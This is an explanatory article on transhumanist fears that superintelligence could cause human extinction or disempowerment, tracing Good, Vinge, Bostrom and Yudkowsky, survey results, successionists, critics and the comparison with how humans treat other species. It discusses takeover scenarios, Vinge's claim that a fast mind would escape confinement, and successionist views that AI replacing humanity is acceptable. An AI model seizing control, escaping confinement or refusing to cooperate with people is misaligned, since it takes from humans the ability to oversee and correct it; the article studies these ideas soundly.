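# Why many transhumanists fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and the argument from how humans treat other species

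## Transhumanism, superintelligence and existential risk

Transhumanism is an intellectual and cultural movement whose members want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. Many of them hope for artificial intelligence far more capable than any person, but also think it could wipe out humanity. They often argue that many other species suffered when humans became the most capable species on Earth, and that humans might suffer similarly if a machine became more capable than they are.

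### What transhumanists want

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defined transhumanism in the Transhumanist FAQ, written for the World Transhumanist Association (now Humanity+). It is the view that people can and should fundamentally improve the human condition through applied reason, especially by developing technologies that eliminate ageing and greatly enhance mental and physical capacities, and by making them widely available. It is also the study of what those technologies might do, including their dangers, so concern about the technology is part of transhumanism. Transhumanists assume that the human species in its present form is at an early stage of its development. The essay *Transhumanist Values* describes human nature as "a work-in-progress".

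Transhumanists hope for what they call posthumans, beings whose basic capacities exceed those of present people by so much that they are no longer clearly human. Transhumanist writing also uses the comparison between species to express an ambition. Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?*, a later edition of the same FAQ, says many in the movement yearn for, among other things, unlimited youth, control over their own moods, and intellects as far above any living genius "as humans are above other primates".

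A posthuman might be a person who has accumulated many improvements through genetic engineering, drugs and implants, an AI built from scratch, or an upload, which is a mind transferred from a brain to a computer. One proposed way to make an upload is to cut a brain into thin slices, scan them under an electron microscope, work out how the hundred billion or so neurons connect and how each connection behaves, and then run the same computation on a machine. Another is to replace the neurons one at a time until none of the originals is left. Nobody has done either with a human brain. Uploading is attractive because an upload would not age, could keep back-up copies of itself, and would think faster on a faster computer. Philosophers disagree about when, if ever, an upload would be the same person as the original.

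Humanity+ says it aims to give existing people the option of becoming posthuman, and that replacing them with better beings would be wrong. This commitment supports both speed and caution. About 150,000 people die every day, so Humanity+ reckons that a week's delay in life extension means a million more deaths, which is a reason to hurry. But hurrying is unwise if the technology might kill everyone it was supposed to benefit.

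*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg et al., 1998) states both the hopes and the worries. Twenty-two people, including Bostrom, drafted it. Others have since revised it, and the board of Humanity+ adopted it in March 2009. The first point looks forward to overcoming ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to Earth. The third warns that people could plausibly lose "most, or even all, of what we hold valuable", and the fifth calls for heavy funding to reduce existential risks. The Declaration does not single out AI as a danger. It mentions artificial intellects only in the seventh point, which lists them with humans and non-human animals among the beings whose well-being it advocates.

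The FAQ is more direct about AI. Humanity+ saw no threat to human existence from the systems of the early 2000s, but held that a carelessly or maliciously designed superintelligence, hostile or indifferent to people, "could cause our extinction". A few paragraphs later, the FAQ calls superintelligence "especially worth promoting" because it could help people manage other dangers, such as weapons built from molecule-sized machines. Both passages have stood in the same document for two decades, and they don't contradict each other, since someone who thinks the outcome depends on how people build superintelligence can both strongly want it and fear it.

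### Superintelligence

The idea comes from outside the organised movement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician and wartime codebreaker I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than any that people could design. The better machine could then do the same, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

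Good concluded that people would never have to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) reproduced the full passage in *Technological Singularity*, but writers who quote Good often leave out the condition.

Good's reasoning leads to a better machine, but it does not establish how much better. Suppose the first machine improves on its own design by 10%, the next manages 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Capability then levels off roughly a fifth above where it started. If every machine manages the full 10%, the fiftieth is more than a hundred times as capable as the first. Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how fast improvements become harder to find, and a definition can't settle that. Good was also wrong about timing, since he thought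 it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He was not writing mainly as a pessimist, and the abstract of his paper opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine".

"Superintelligence" is now the usual word. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science, so a program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. The intellect could run on one computer, a network or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious.

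Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they are worse than a single person at many tasks (you cannot have a real-time conversation with the scientific community). Corporations and states may already be superhuman entities, as people sometimes argue, but they are not superintelligences in Bostrom's sense. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter against rushing to build such systems, similarly defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

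Vinge distinguished the speed of a mind from its quality. He thought a human-level mind running a million times faster than its owners would find a way out of confinement. But a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would probably not produce any human insight. A superintelligence in the fuller sense would differ from people in quality, as people differ from dogs, and Vinge admitted that it is hard to say precisely what that would be like.

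### Existential risk, extinction and disempowerment

The term "existential risk" comes from Bostrom's *Existential risks* (2002), a paper in the transhumanist *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. A risk is existential if a bad outcome would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or severely and permanently damage its potential. The field of existential risk studies grew from this paper, and Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, describe its first wave as resting on an explicitly transhumanist worldview.

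Bostrom defined existential risk by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and how badly. Having your car stolen is personal and endurable. Genocide is terminal for the people it targets, but local. The thinning of the ozone layer is global, but people can cope with it or recover. An existential risk is both global and terminal. This excludes even a world war with conventional weapons, which Bostrom counted as endurable because humanity could eventually rebuild. Nobody gets a second attempt after an existential disaster, so the usual way of handling danger (see what goes wrong, limit the damage, do better next time) does not work.

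Bostrom's clause about potential means that humanity would also suffer an existential disaster if it survived but could never develop into anything posthuman. Anyone who accepts this cannot solve the problem by permanently banning advanced technology, which helps to explain why so few of the transhumanists who fear AI want to abandon the whole project.

The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" covers more than humanity. If machines killed everyone and then built a flourishing civilisation of their own, intelligent life from Earth would still exist, and whether its potential had shrunk would be debatable. Bostrom does add that humankind as a whole is in peril in such cases. In present-day debates about AI, people usually have in mind humanity's extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what it could have become.

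Badly made superintelligence appears twice in Bostrom's catalogue of disasters. In the first entry, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked and everyone else. Bostrom placed this fourth in a rough ranking of ways intelligent life could end suddenly, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion.

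In the second entry, a superintelligence with faulty goals takes over and carries out those goals. Humans might survive, and might even be comfortable, but they would no longer decide what happens to them. This loss of control over their own future, whether or not they survive, is now called disempowerment. It is an existential disaster if it lasts and costs humanity most of its potential, but not if people regain control after ten years. Vinge suspected that extinction might not be the scariest possibility, and asked readers to think of the different ways people relate to animals.

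Humanity+ considered any estimate below 20% "unduly optimistic" for the chance that an existential disaster of any kind strikes before people can become posthuman. The FAQ says such estimates are largely subjective and gives no calculation for this one. The figure is best read as a sign of how worried the movement's leading writers were in about 2003.

### Alignment and the second species argument

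The giant calculator does what its user asked without malfunctioning, but the user forgot to mention everything else that people care about. Bostrom says the designers have promoted a subgoal to a supergoal. Solving the problem was supposed to serve some human purpose, but the machine pursues it as an end in itself. Alignment is the task of preventing this by making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend and value. A system that doesn't fit is misaligned, though it need not be hostile, and if it is weak it may be no more than a nuisance.

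Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that machines which design better machines could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings". Humanity+ wanted friendliness to humans to be a superintelligence's top goal, and wanted its builders to make a strong case that switching it on was safer than the alternatives before they did so. Vinge doubted that built-in rules would help. He thought that rules strict enough to be effective would make a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that human competition would then favour the rivals. If he was right, knowing how to build a safe machine would not be enough, because somebody would still have a reason to build an unrestricted one.

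The comparison with other species is now called the second species argument. Humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, above all their intelligence, and the fate of those animals now depends largely on human choices. People may soon build AI systems that surpass humans in a similar way. Those systems would then dominate humans, who might fare as badly as many less powerful species have under human dominance.

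### Why the question is no longer remote

Bostrom and Vinge were writing about machines that nobody knew how to build. Leading AI companies now say they aim to build superintelligence within a decade, according to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. One measure of their progress is the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients once paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the most capable agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects, according to the newsletter *AISN 65 measuring automation and superintelligence*. That agent was nowhere near a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, but the newsletter already reported signs of steady improvement, and the figure is now a year old. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before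 2005 or after 2030, and its arrival by 2030 is no longer obviously implausible.

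## How the fear arose among transhumanists, and who among them rejects it

In the 1990s many transhumanists expected someone to build a superintelligent machine. Most people did not, so they had no reason to worry about one. These transhumanists generally held that a mind is something a brain does, so a suitable machine could do it too, and they saw no reason why intelligence should stop at the level of the cleverest human. Some thought such a machine would be built in their own lifetimes. They also thought people had an enormous future, with very long lives and perhaps settlements around other stars, so humanity had a great deal to lose if the machine went wrong.

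These beliefs are reasons to think superintelligence is important, but not to fear it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later warned of its dangers more insistently than anyone, held all these beliefs as a teenager and wanted superintelligence as soon as possible.

### The extropians

The modern movement took shape among the extropians, whose name comes from "extropy", a word they used for the opposite of entropy. Max More, a philosopher, and Tom Morrow started *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Its email list introduced many people to transhumanism. The extropians were optimists, especially about nanotechnology, which they hoped would let people build almost anything cheaply, molecule by molecule.

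Yudkowsky joined the extropians' mailing list and thought its members were aiming too low. In *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) told someone whom *Fortune* magazine had interviewed about nanotechnology that technologies for enhancing intelligence were far more powerful than the material utopia described in the article. Three years later Yudkowsky told the list that a fairly large share of its members were "naive technophiles" who thought they could take "controlled sips from a tidal wave". The programmer Hal Finney answered that many of them did not accept the scenario of runaway AI. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Present dangers to transhumanism* that the complaint was mostly about people who expected nanotechnology to behave like Santa Claus. So as late as 1999, many extropians did not fear superintelligence, because they doubted that it would arrive in the way Yudkowsky described.

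Yudkowsky was not mainly afraid of it either. In a 1998 debate about the singularity, Vinge's name for the upheaval that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, Yudkowsky argued that it would be good and was close to inevitable. Vinge found this view attractive but was wary of it, because many successful ideologies have claimed that something is both good and bound to happen, whether or not either was true. He thought a slow transition would be much safer than a fast one. He feared that two states would race to build a superintelligence, each spying on the other and taking bigger risks as the race neared its end.

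### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky's autobiographical essay *Raised in Technophilia* describes a childhood in which the good people were for technology and the bad people wanted to regulate it. His father used to say that under the present system the government would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine, Yudkowsky read the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle's reply to predictions that the Earth was running out of resources. The predicted famines had not happened, so it was natural to assume that the next warning about technology was another false alarm.

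The young Yudkowsky also argued for building superintelligence quickly. He reasoned that if moral value really exists, a superintelligence will probably discover what it is, and if it does not exist, a world in which the machine kills everyone is no worse than the present one. He concluded that there is nothing to lose by building it. The argument has at least two flaws. A machine could discover what is right and not care, as a person can know the rules of a game without wanting to play. Value might also be real but depend on what people and other feeling creatures care about, in which case a machine that wanted something else would have no reason to protect it.

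In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to create a self-improving AI that would be friendly to people. He already saw that friendliness needed work, but his thinking changed more sharply in late 2002. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, recalls looking back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realising that they would have been disastrous if they had worked at all. He had been used to asking which course of action was best, but he now saw that even with a sound argument for the best course, nature was "still allowed to say 'So what?' and kill you". If every available plan is fatal, choosing the best one does not help, and it is sensible to wait for a better plan.

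Yudkowsky remained a transhumanist. In 2025 he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, who leads the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to the book, they call themselves ardent fans of most technology but say that rushed superintelligence would very likely kill everyone. "We do think humanity should build artificial superintelligence someday," they write, but they want people to back off for the foreseeable future and learn much more first. They also say a future locked into the values of present-day humans would be dystopian, which few opponents of technology would say.

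### Bostrom and Joy

Bostrom brought the worry into academic philosophy. In 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), the movement's main organisation. Four years later he published the paper that defined existential risk, which is also the movement's best-known catalogue of disasters. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) reached readers who had never heard of the extropians.

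Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems and an outsider to transhumanism, had meanwhile given a louder warning in his *Wired* article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Joy (2000) dated his unease to the day he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which described people gaining near immortality by merging with robotic technology. Joy thought Kurzweil was understating both the dangers and the chance of a bad outcome.

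Much of what frightened Joy came from enthusiasts. The dystopian passage that troubled Joy most was in Kurzweil's book, and Kurzweil had taken it from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Joy also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors. Moravec supported intelligent robots, so both sides were already using the comparison between species in 2000.

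Joy proposed giving up dangerous lines of research altogether. Most transhumanists rejected this because a permanent ban would itself be an existential disaster in Bostrom's sense. Scott Alexander, a writer in the rationalist community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, made the same objection in an October 2026 open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker. He asked for time to solve alignment, but called a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

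### How many transhumanists are afraid

The views of a few prominent people do not show that many transhumanists hold this fear. Several surveys of transhumanists have asked related questions, but their reported results do not include the share who expect AI to wipe out humanity.

More than 1,100 members answered the WTA's surveys in 2004 and 2005. The sociologist James Hughes, then a leading figure in the association, used them to find ten statements that could identify a transhumanist. *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views* (Hughes, 2007) reports that 92% thought it would be good if people could become many times more intelligent, and 78% would consider uploading their minds if they could not otherwise go on as conscious persons. It also reports that 94% thought people had a better chance of turning new technology to their advantage by being open to it than by banning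 it. Nearly all members also thought self-aware machines are possible. None of the ten statements is about dangerous AI, but Hughes was looking for statements on which members agreed, so a question that divided them would not have made the list.

The WTA's third survey, released in January 2008, looks more ominous. Reynolds (2008) reported in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* that almost a third of respondents expected emerging technologies to cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Only 46% believed that humans and posthumans could coexist in one society. Reynolds, a critic of the movement, concluded that a large minority were happy to promote technologies they expected to do great harm.

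That depends on what respondents took "cataclysmic" to mean. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that Hughes and Bostrom founded, later put almost the same statement to its audience, with 2050 as the date. In *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, Hughes (2013) found that 52% of people who supported singularitarianism, roughly the belief that a singularity is coming and matters greatly, agreed with the statement, compared with 31% of those who did not support singularitarianism. Hughes pointed out that some supporters do fear every singularity except the one they prefer. Still, many respondents probably read "cataclysmic" as "huge and sudden" rather than "terrible".

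The IEET also polled its readers about survival. *Who, us worry?* (2009) described them as mostly optimistic about civilisation's chances this century. The IEET (2010) then asked how worried they were about human extinction in the next hundred years. Of those who answered, 21% were very worried, 40% thought it perhaps improbable but impossible to rule out, and a third dismissed the idea as rubbish. The 2010 poll is the nearest thing to a measurement of the fear, but it covers every cause of extinction, from pandemics to asteroids.

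Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, reported on a larger poll, an online questionnaire answered by 818 people, many of them presumably reached through the social media accounts of well-known transhumanists. Each person could choose only one prediction for the next 50 to 100 years, so the answers don't show how many feared extinction without thinking it the most likely outcome. Accelerating progress followed by a singularity was chosen by 56.5%, and extinction by only 3.7%, about thirty people. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 20% and the chance of a singularity at 60% would have chosen the singularity, and so perhaps would someone who expected the singularity to be fatal.

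The claim that many transhumanists fear AI therefore rests mostly on what the movement's organisations and leading writers have published. These publications include the Declaration, the FAQ and a statement on AI that the WTA's board adopted unanimously on 1 March 2005, which First Things' *Should machines one day be given the right to vote* (2005) reprinted. The board supported more capable AI, but said that any system powerful enough to pose a potential risk "must be designed with adequate safeguards". These documents are good evidence that the concern was respectable within the movement and that its leaders shared it. They do not show that most transhumanists expect AI to kill everyone, and the polls, though weak evidence, suggest that most do not.

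### Transhumanists who are not afraid

Kurzweil is optimistic because he expects people to merge with their machines, with a singularity around 2045, so there would be no separate population of superintelligences for humans to lose to. But connecting brains to computers is slow medical work, and a company that can build a superintelligence from scratch has no need to wait for it. Kurzweil's answer works well if human enhancement keeps pace with AI, but is much weaker if AI is years ahead.

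In the 1998 debate, More found human-level AI fairly plausible but thought superintelligence was much more remote, and he rejected the idea that everything would change within days or weeks of its arrival. He later proposed a "proactionary principle", under which people should consider what they would lose by forgoing a technology as carefully as the harm from using it. If he is right about the speed of change, people will have time to notice and correct mistakes, but they would still need to know how, and they could also lose control slowly.

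Hughes objected partly on political grounds. He reported that many transhumanists dismiss singularitarianism as a religious belief in a "TechnoRapture", and that a third of the transhumanists in the 2013 survey were hostile or indifferent to it. Hughes himself thought that old stories about the end of the world lead people to overestimate the chance of a sudden take-off. He thought an accumulation of smaller effects was much more likely and would be easier for democracies to manage. He still thought AI could do harm, and asked whether his readers were prepared to support international police action against unsafe AI, and circuit breakers on the internet that might contain an outbreak but would also help repressive governments. In the 2013 survey, every group in the IEET's audience wanted the institute to give global catastrophic risks more attention.

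### Successionists

Successionists accept much of the forecast that alarms Yudkowsky. They think AI may well replace humanity, but they consider this acceptable or even good. Moravec called future robots our "mind children" and thought people should help them along and then retire, as parents do. He also described a gentler arrangement in which old-style humans keep the Earth and there is harsh competition everywhere else. In *The Artilect War* (2005), the computer scientist Hugo de Garis predicted that a war over whether to build godlike machines would kill billions of people, but he still favored building them.

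Some of the best-known successionists today are prominent in AI rather than in the transhumanist movement. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for success). Sutton imagined AIs refusing to cooperate and killing everyone, then asked, "is it so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life"? They also cite a *New York Times* account of an argument between Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Page expected people to merge with machines and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best won. When Musk said that this would doom humanity, Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life merely because of their species.

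Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they care about non-human minds too, and that a carelessly built superintelligence would probably not be a worthy heir. It might not be conscious, and even if it were, it might not want to fill the universe with flourishing conscious beings. Successionists may therefore be wrong to expect that they would admire an AI that replaced humanity. Whether replacement by a worthy heir would be bad is a separate, ethical question.

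Musk's position is now in dispute. On 3 August 2014 he posted that he hoped people were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was increasingly probable (quoted on the quotation site Quotewise; dated in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*). A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system, so the post plainly expressed worry. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

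Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, collected the reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also took Musk to mean that people are building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) described a milder change, in which Musk had recast his warning but still stressed the risks of AI. Musk's sentence allows either reading, because it names something that would count as success without specifying whether any people survive. The metaphor fits Marcus's reading better, since a boot loader has nothing to do once the operating system is running, but one sentence on social media is weak evidence for a plan to replace humanity.

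### Critics of the whole outlook

The sociologist Steve Fuller, who is sympathetic to transhumanism, finds the fear "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". In an essay for the IEET, he complained that Bostrom treats risk only as a threat, when a proactionary thinker would ask what radical change makes possible. Fuller's model is Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist who worked out how people might live after a nuclear war. Fuller thinks this sort of preparation brought benefits even though the war never came, possibly including the internet. He also thinks a catastrophe that kills a substantial part of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everybody.

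Kahn's idea of rebuilding society in new ways after a disaster requires survivors, and Bostrom was concerned with cases in which there are none. Fuller is entitled to think such cases improbable, but the Cold War is weak evidence for that, because nuclear weapons cannot hunt down survivors, as an advanced AI might. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of excessive caution, though not in reply to Fuller. They reject the precautionary principle and say they are not guarding against a fringe risk "just to be on the safe side". They think disaster is the likely result of present policy. If they are right, even someone who enjoys taking risks should decline this one.

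Fuller also asks where the cyborgs are in Bostrom's story. He thinks that humans only happen to have the body of *Homo sapiens*, and that a human mind might be better off somewhere else. He worries most that people come to want whatever world they expect to get, because wanting it makes them feel secure. Many transhumanists would agree with him about bodies, but a machine that kills people without first copying their minds does not transfer those minds to anything better.

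Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, in *Calamity Theory* (2021), object that writers on existential risk pay too little attention to how unequally danger falls. Some communities and ways of life are far more at risk than others, and some have already seen their world end. This is a fair criticism of a literature that ranks a genocide below a threat to the whole species because the genocide is local. But it does not make human extinction less likely, and extinction would also kill the communities Schuster and Woods have in mind.

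The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make a harsher attack in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They group transhumanism with extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that people who hold these views started and funded the race to build general AI, and that talk of utopia and extinction distracts from the harm AI companies already do. Torres now goes further and calls Alexander and Yudkowsky pro-extinctionists, because they hope for a good future in which posthumans take over. Torres adds that almost nobody outside this small community wants such a future, and that its supporters have not thought about how everyone else would react to a handover of power. People might fight it, which is close to what de Garis predicted from the opposite side.

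When Gebru and Torres first used the label, Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied that it resembled a conspiracy theory and ignored transhumanists on the left. The movement is politically mixed. In the poll that Pellissier reported, 32.7% called themselves liberal, 27.4% libertarian and 16.9% socialist. Yudkowsky and Soares say that wiping out humanity would be a grotesque tragedy and that they want humans, or their descendants, to live alongside new kinds of minds. Torres and Yudkowsky disagree partly about the word "extinction". If everyone freely became posthuman over several centuries, Torres would count the human species as extinct, while Yudkowsky would probably say that humanity had grown up. Using the same word for that and for a machine killing eight billion people would be misleading.

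Some critics suspect that the fear is a kind of promotion, because admitting the dangers first makes the transhumanist project look responsible and protects it from attack. This may be true of some companies, but it fits Yudkowsky badly, since he has spent years asking people not to build advanced AI. The motives of the people who give a warning also don't determine whether it is correct.

### How far the fear has spread

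AI researchers now take the possibility seriously too. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed about 2,700 people who had published at six leading conferences, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024). Half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or more. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reported that between two-fifths and half gave it more than 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Some headlines mentioned only extinction, but these estimates also cover disempowerment.

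Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 people whom AI Impacts invited to take its survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* explained that he declined after reading the questions because he thought they took the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* rebuts a different complaint, that only a handful of participants had reached the questions about extinction, when at least 95% answered some version of each type. This doesn't address Dietterich's objection, since only about one in seven of those invited took part, and people who were worried about AI may have been more willing to do so.

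But when researchers described their concerns in their own words in RAI's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, and the subject did not reach the top ten concerns. The two results are compatible, because a person can think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Together they suggest that many AI researchers regard extinction as a real possibility but few regard it as the main problem.

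People who work on existential risk are far more pessimistic. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on the subject gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Commenters on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* questioned how well the attendees represented the whole field. Most people who think the risk is negligible do not go to summits about it, so the estimate reflects the views of people who were already worried.

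In September 2026, warnings came from inside Anthropic, a leading AI company. Jacob Coxon resigned after three years there and at OpenAI researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Coxon said the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, but said the company was "trying its best".

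## The comparison with other species and the premises it needs

In September 2026 Soares also described on a news programme how AI might kill people. He spoke of AI "treating humans like we treat any other animal", gathering power, using up resources that people need and making the world uninhabitable for them, with the excuse "Sorry, it's nothing personal". One of the anchors said that she kills ants in her kitchen and puts down poison without hating them, and that she would expect a more intelligent AI to follow the same logic. *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026), an article by the animal rights group Rise for Animals, reports the exchange.

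Writers have made this comparison since 1863, using many different animals. The choice of animal matters because sheepdogs, battery hens and extinct rhinoceroses have fared very differently under human power.

### Horses, chickens, gorillas and ants

The earliest well-known version of the comparison is *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863. Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer and later a novelist, applied the theory of evolution to machinery and predicted that people would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought people would probably be better off that way, because they generally treat their horses and sheep kindly out of need, and machines would need people. Butler was at least half joking, but he ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. Nine years later, in *Erewhon*, a satirical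 novel about a country that has banned machinery, he argued that people in comfortable captivity would rank no higher than "the beasts of the field", and that to accept this was to accept "so dishonourable a future".

The mathematician Alan Turing also worried about humanity's standing. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk, Turing (1951) supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient, perhaps by cutting the power at the right moments, but said that even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared the danger to being overtaken by the pig or the rat, which nobody worries about because pigs and rats have shown no sign of getting cleverer. In another talk that year, he said people should expect the machines to take control eventually, and mentioned *Erewhon*.

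Vinge's version of the comparison is about exploitation. He thought the machine that Good had described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of "rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees". When he asked readers to "think of the different ways we relate to animals", he meant the animals people put to work as much as the ones they kill. In his view, a world run by superhuman minds would still have jobs for minds of roughly human ability. Some of these minds might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very humanlike, but so single-mindedly devoted to one task that people in 1993 would have put them in a mental hospital. These minds might not be flesh-and-blood humans, but they might be the closest thing to humans left.

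Farm animals are now a common comparison. In *Homo Deus* (2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari advised anyone who wondered how superintelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary people to look at how people treat less intelligent animals. He admitted that the analogy is imperfect, but thought it the best one we can observe rather than imagine. Because cyborgs are enhanced people, his warning is partly about transhumanists who hope to become posthuman. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in a 2025 interview that if you want to know what life is like when you are not the top intelligence, you should ask a chicken. Rise for Animals describes a scenario in which machines farm people, breeding, using and slaughtering them, and suggests that this may be more frightening than extinction.

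Bostrom's comparison with gorillas is milder. He observed in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and said that humanity's fate would depend in the same way on a superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, developed this into the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines with substantially greater intelligence. Edoardo Campanella, writing in the Taipei Times, traces the name to the ancestors of today's gorillas, which about ten million years ago gave rise by chance to the lineage that led to humans, and so brought about their own marginalisation. Russell says in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re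 Wrong*, an article based on the book, that chimpanzees survive "only because we deign to allow it".

The AI researcher Richard Ngo used the name "second species argument" in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He warned that people might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future. That would disempower humanity but would not necessarily kill anyone.

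Other writers predict that humans will die. The physicist Max Tegmark, whose book *Life 3.0* appeared in 2017, often points out that people wiped out the West African black rhinoceros because they were smarter than the rhinos and had different goals, not because they hated them. Stephen Hawking's last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018), puts the reader in charge of a hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill. The ants drown even though the reader bears them no malice. Moravec's example was the South American marsupials that died out after competitors arrived from the north.

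Some of these predictions are stronger than others. Horses, chickens and the extinct rhinoceros all came to depend on human decisions, so anyone who predicts domestication, farming or extinction for humans is also predicting that humans will depend on AI's decisions. Bostrom and Russell predict only this dependence, which makes their version the easiest to defend.

### The argument in four premises

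People who make the comparison in a sentence or two leave most of the reasoning to the listener. In full, it is:

1. Humans dominate other species because of their superior abilities.
2. That dominance has been bad for those species.
3. AI will have a similar advantage over humans.
4. AI will act on its advantage as humans acted on theirs.

So AI will probably be bad for humans.

Some versions leave out some of the four steps. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a survey that drew on the group's own list of arguments for AI risk. In that list, the second species argument goes directly from humanity's superior cognitive and coordination abilities to the conclusion that AI will dominate humans, and does not include a claim about whether dominance is bad. As with Butler's well-kept horses, the weaker party may live comfortably if the dominant one is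 kind, so a prediction of harm also needs the premises about how humans have behaved and how AI will behave.

The premise about superior abilities doesn't require humans to be better at everything. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, it would then be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees, yet humans dominate them anyway. This answers Kelly well, but it does not settle which human abilities led to human dominance. If the decisive one turned out to be something that AI lacks, the third premise would be doubtful.

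The word "bad" in the second premise could refer to a species' numbers or to the lives of its individual members. Far more chickens are alive today than before people domesticated them, so by numbers, human dominance has been very good for chickens. Hinton presumably meant the lives of individual birds. That measure is more useful for a forecast about people, since few would take comfort in a future where ten billion humans lived in cages.

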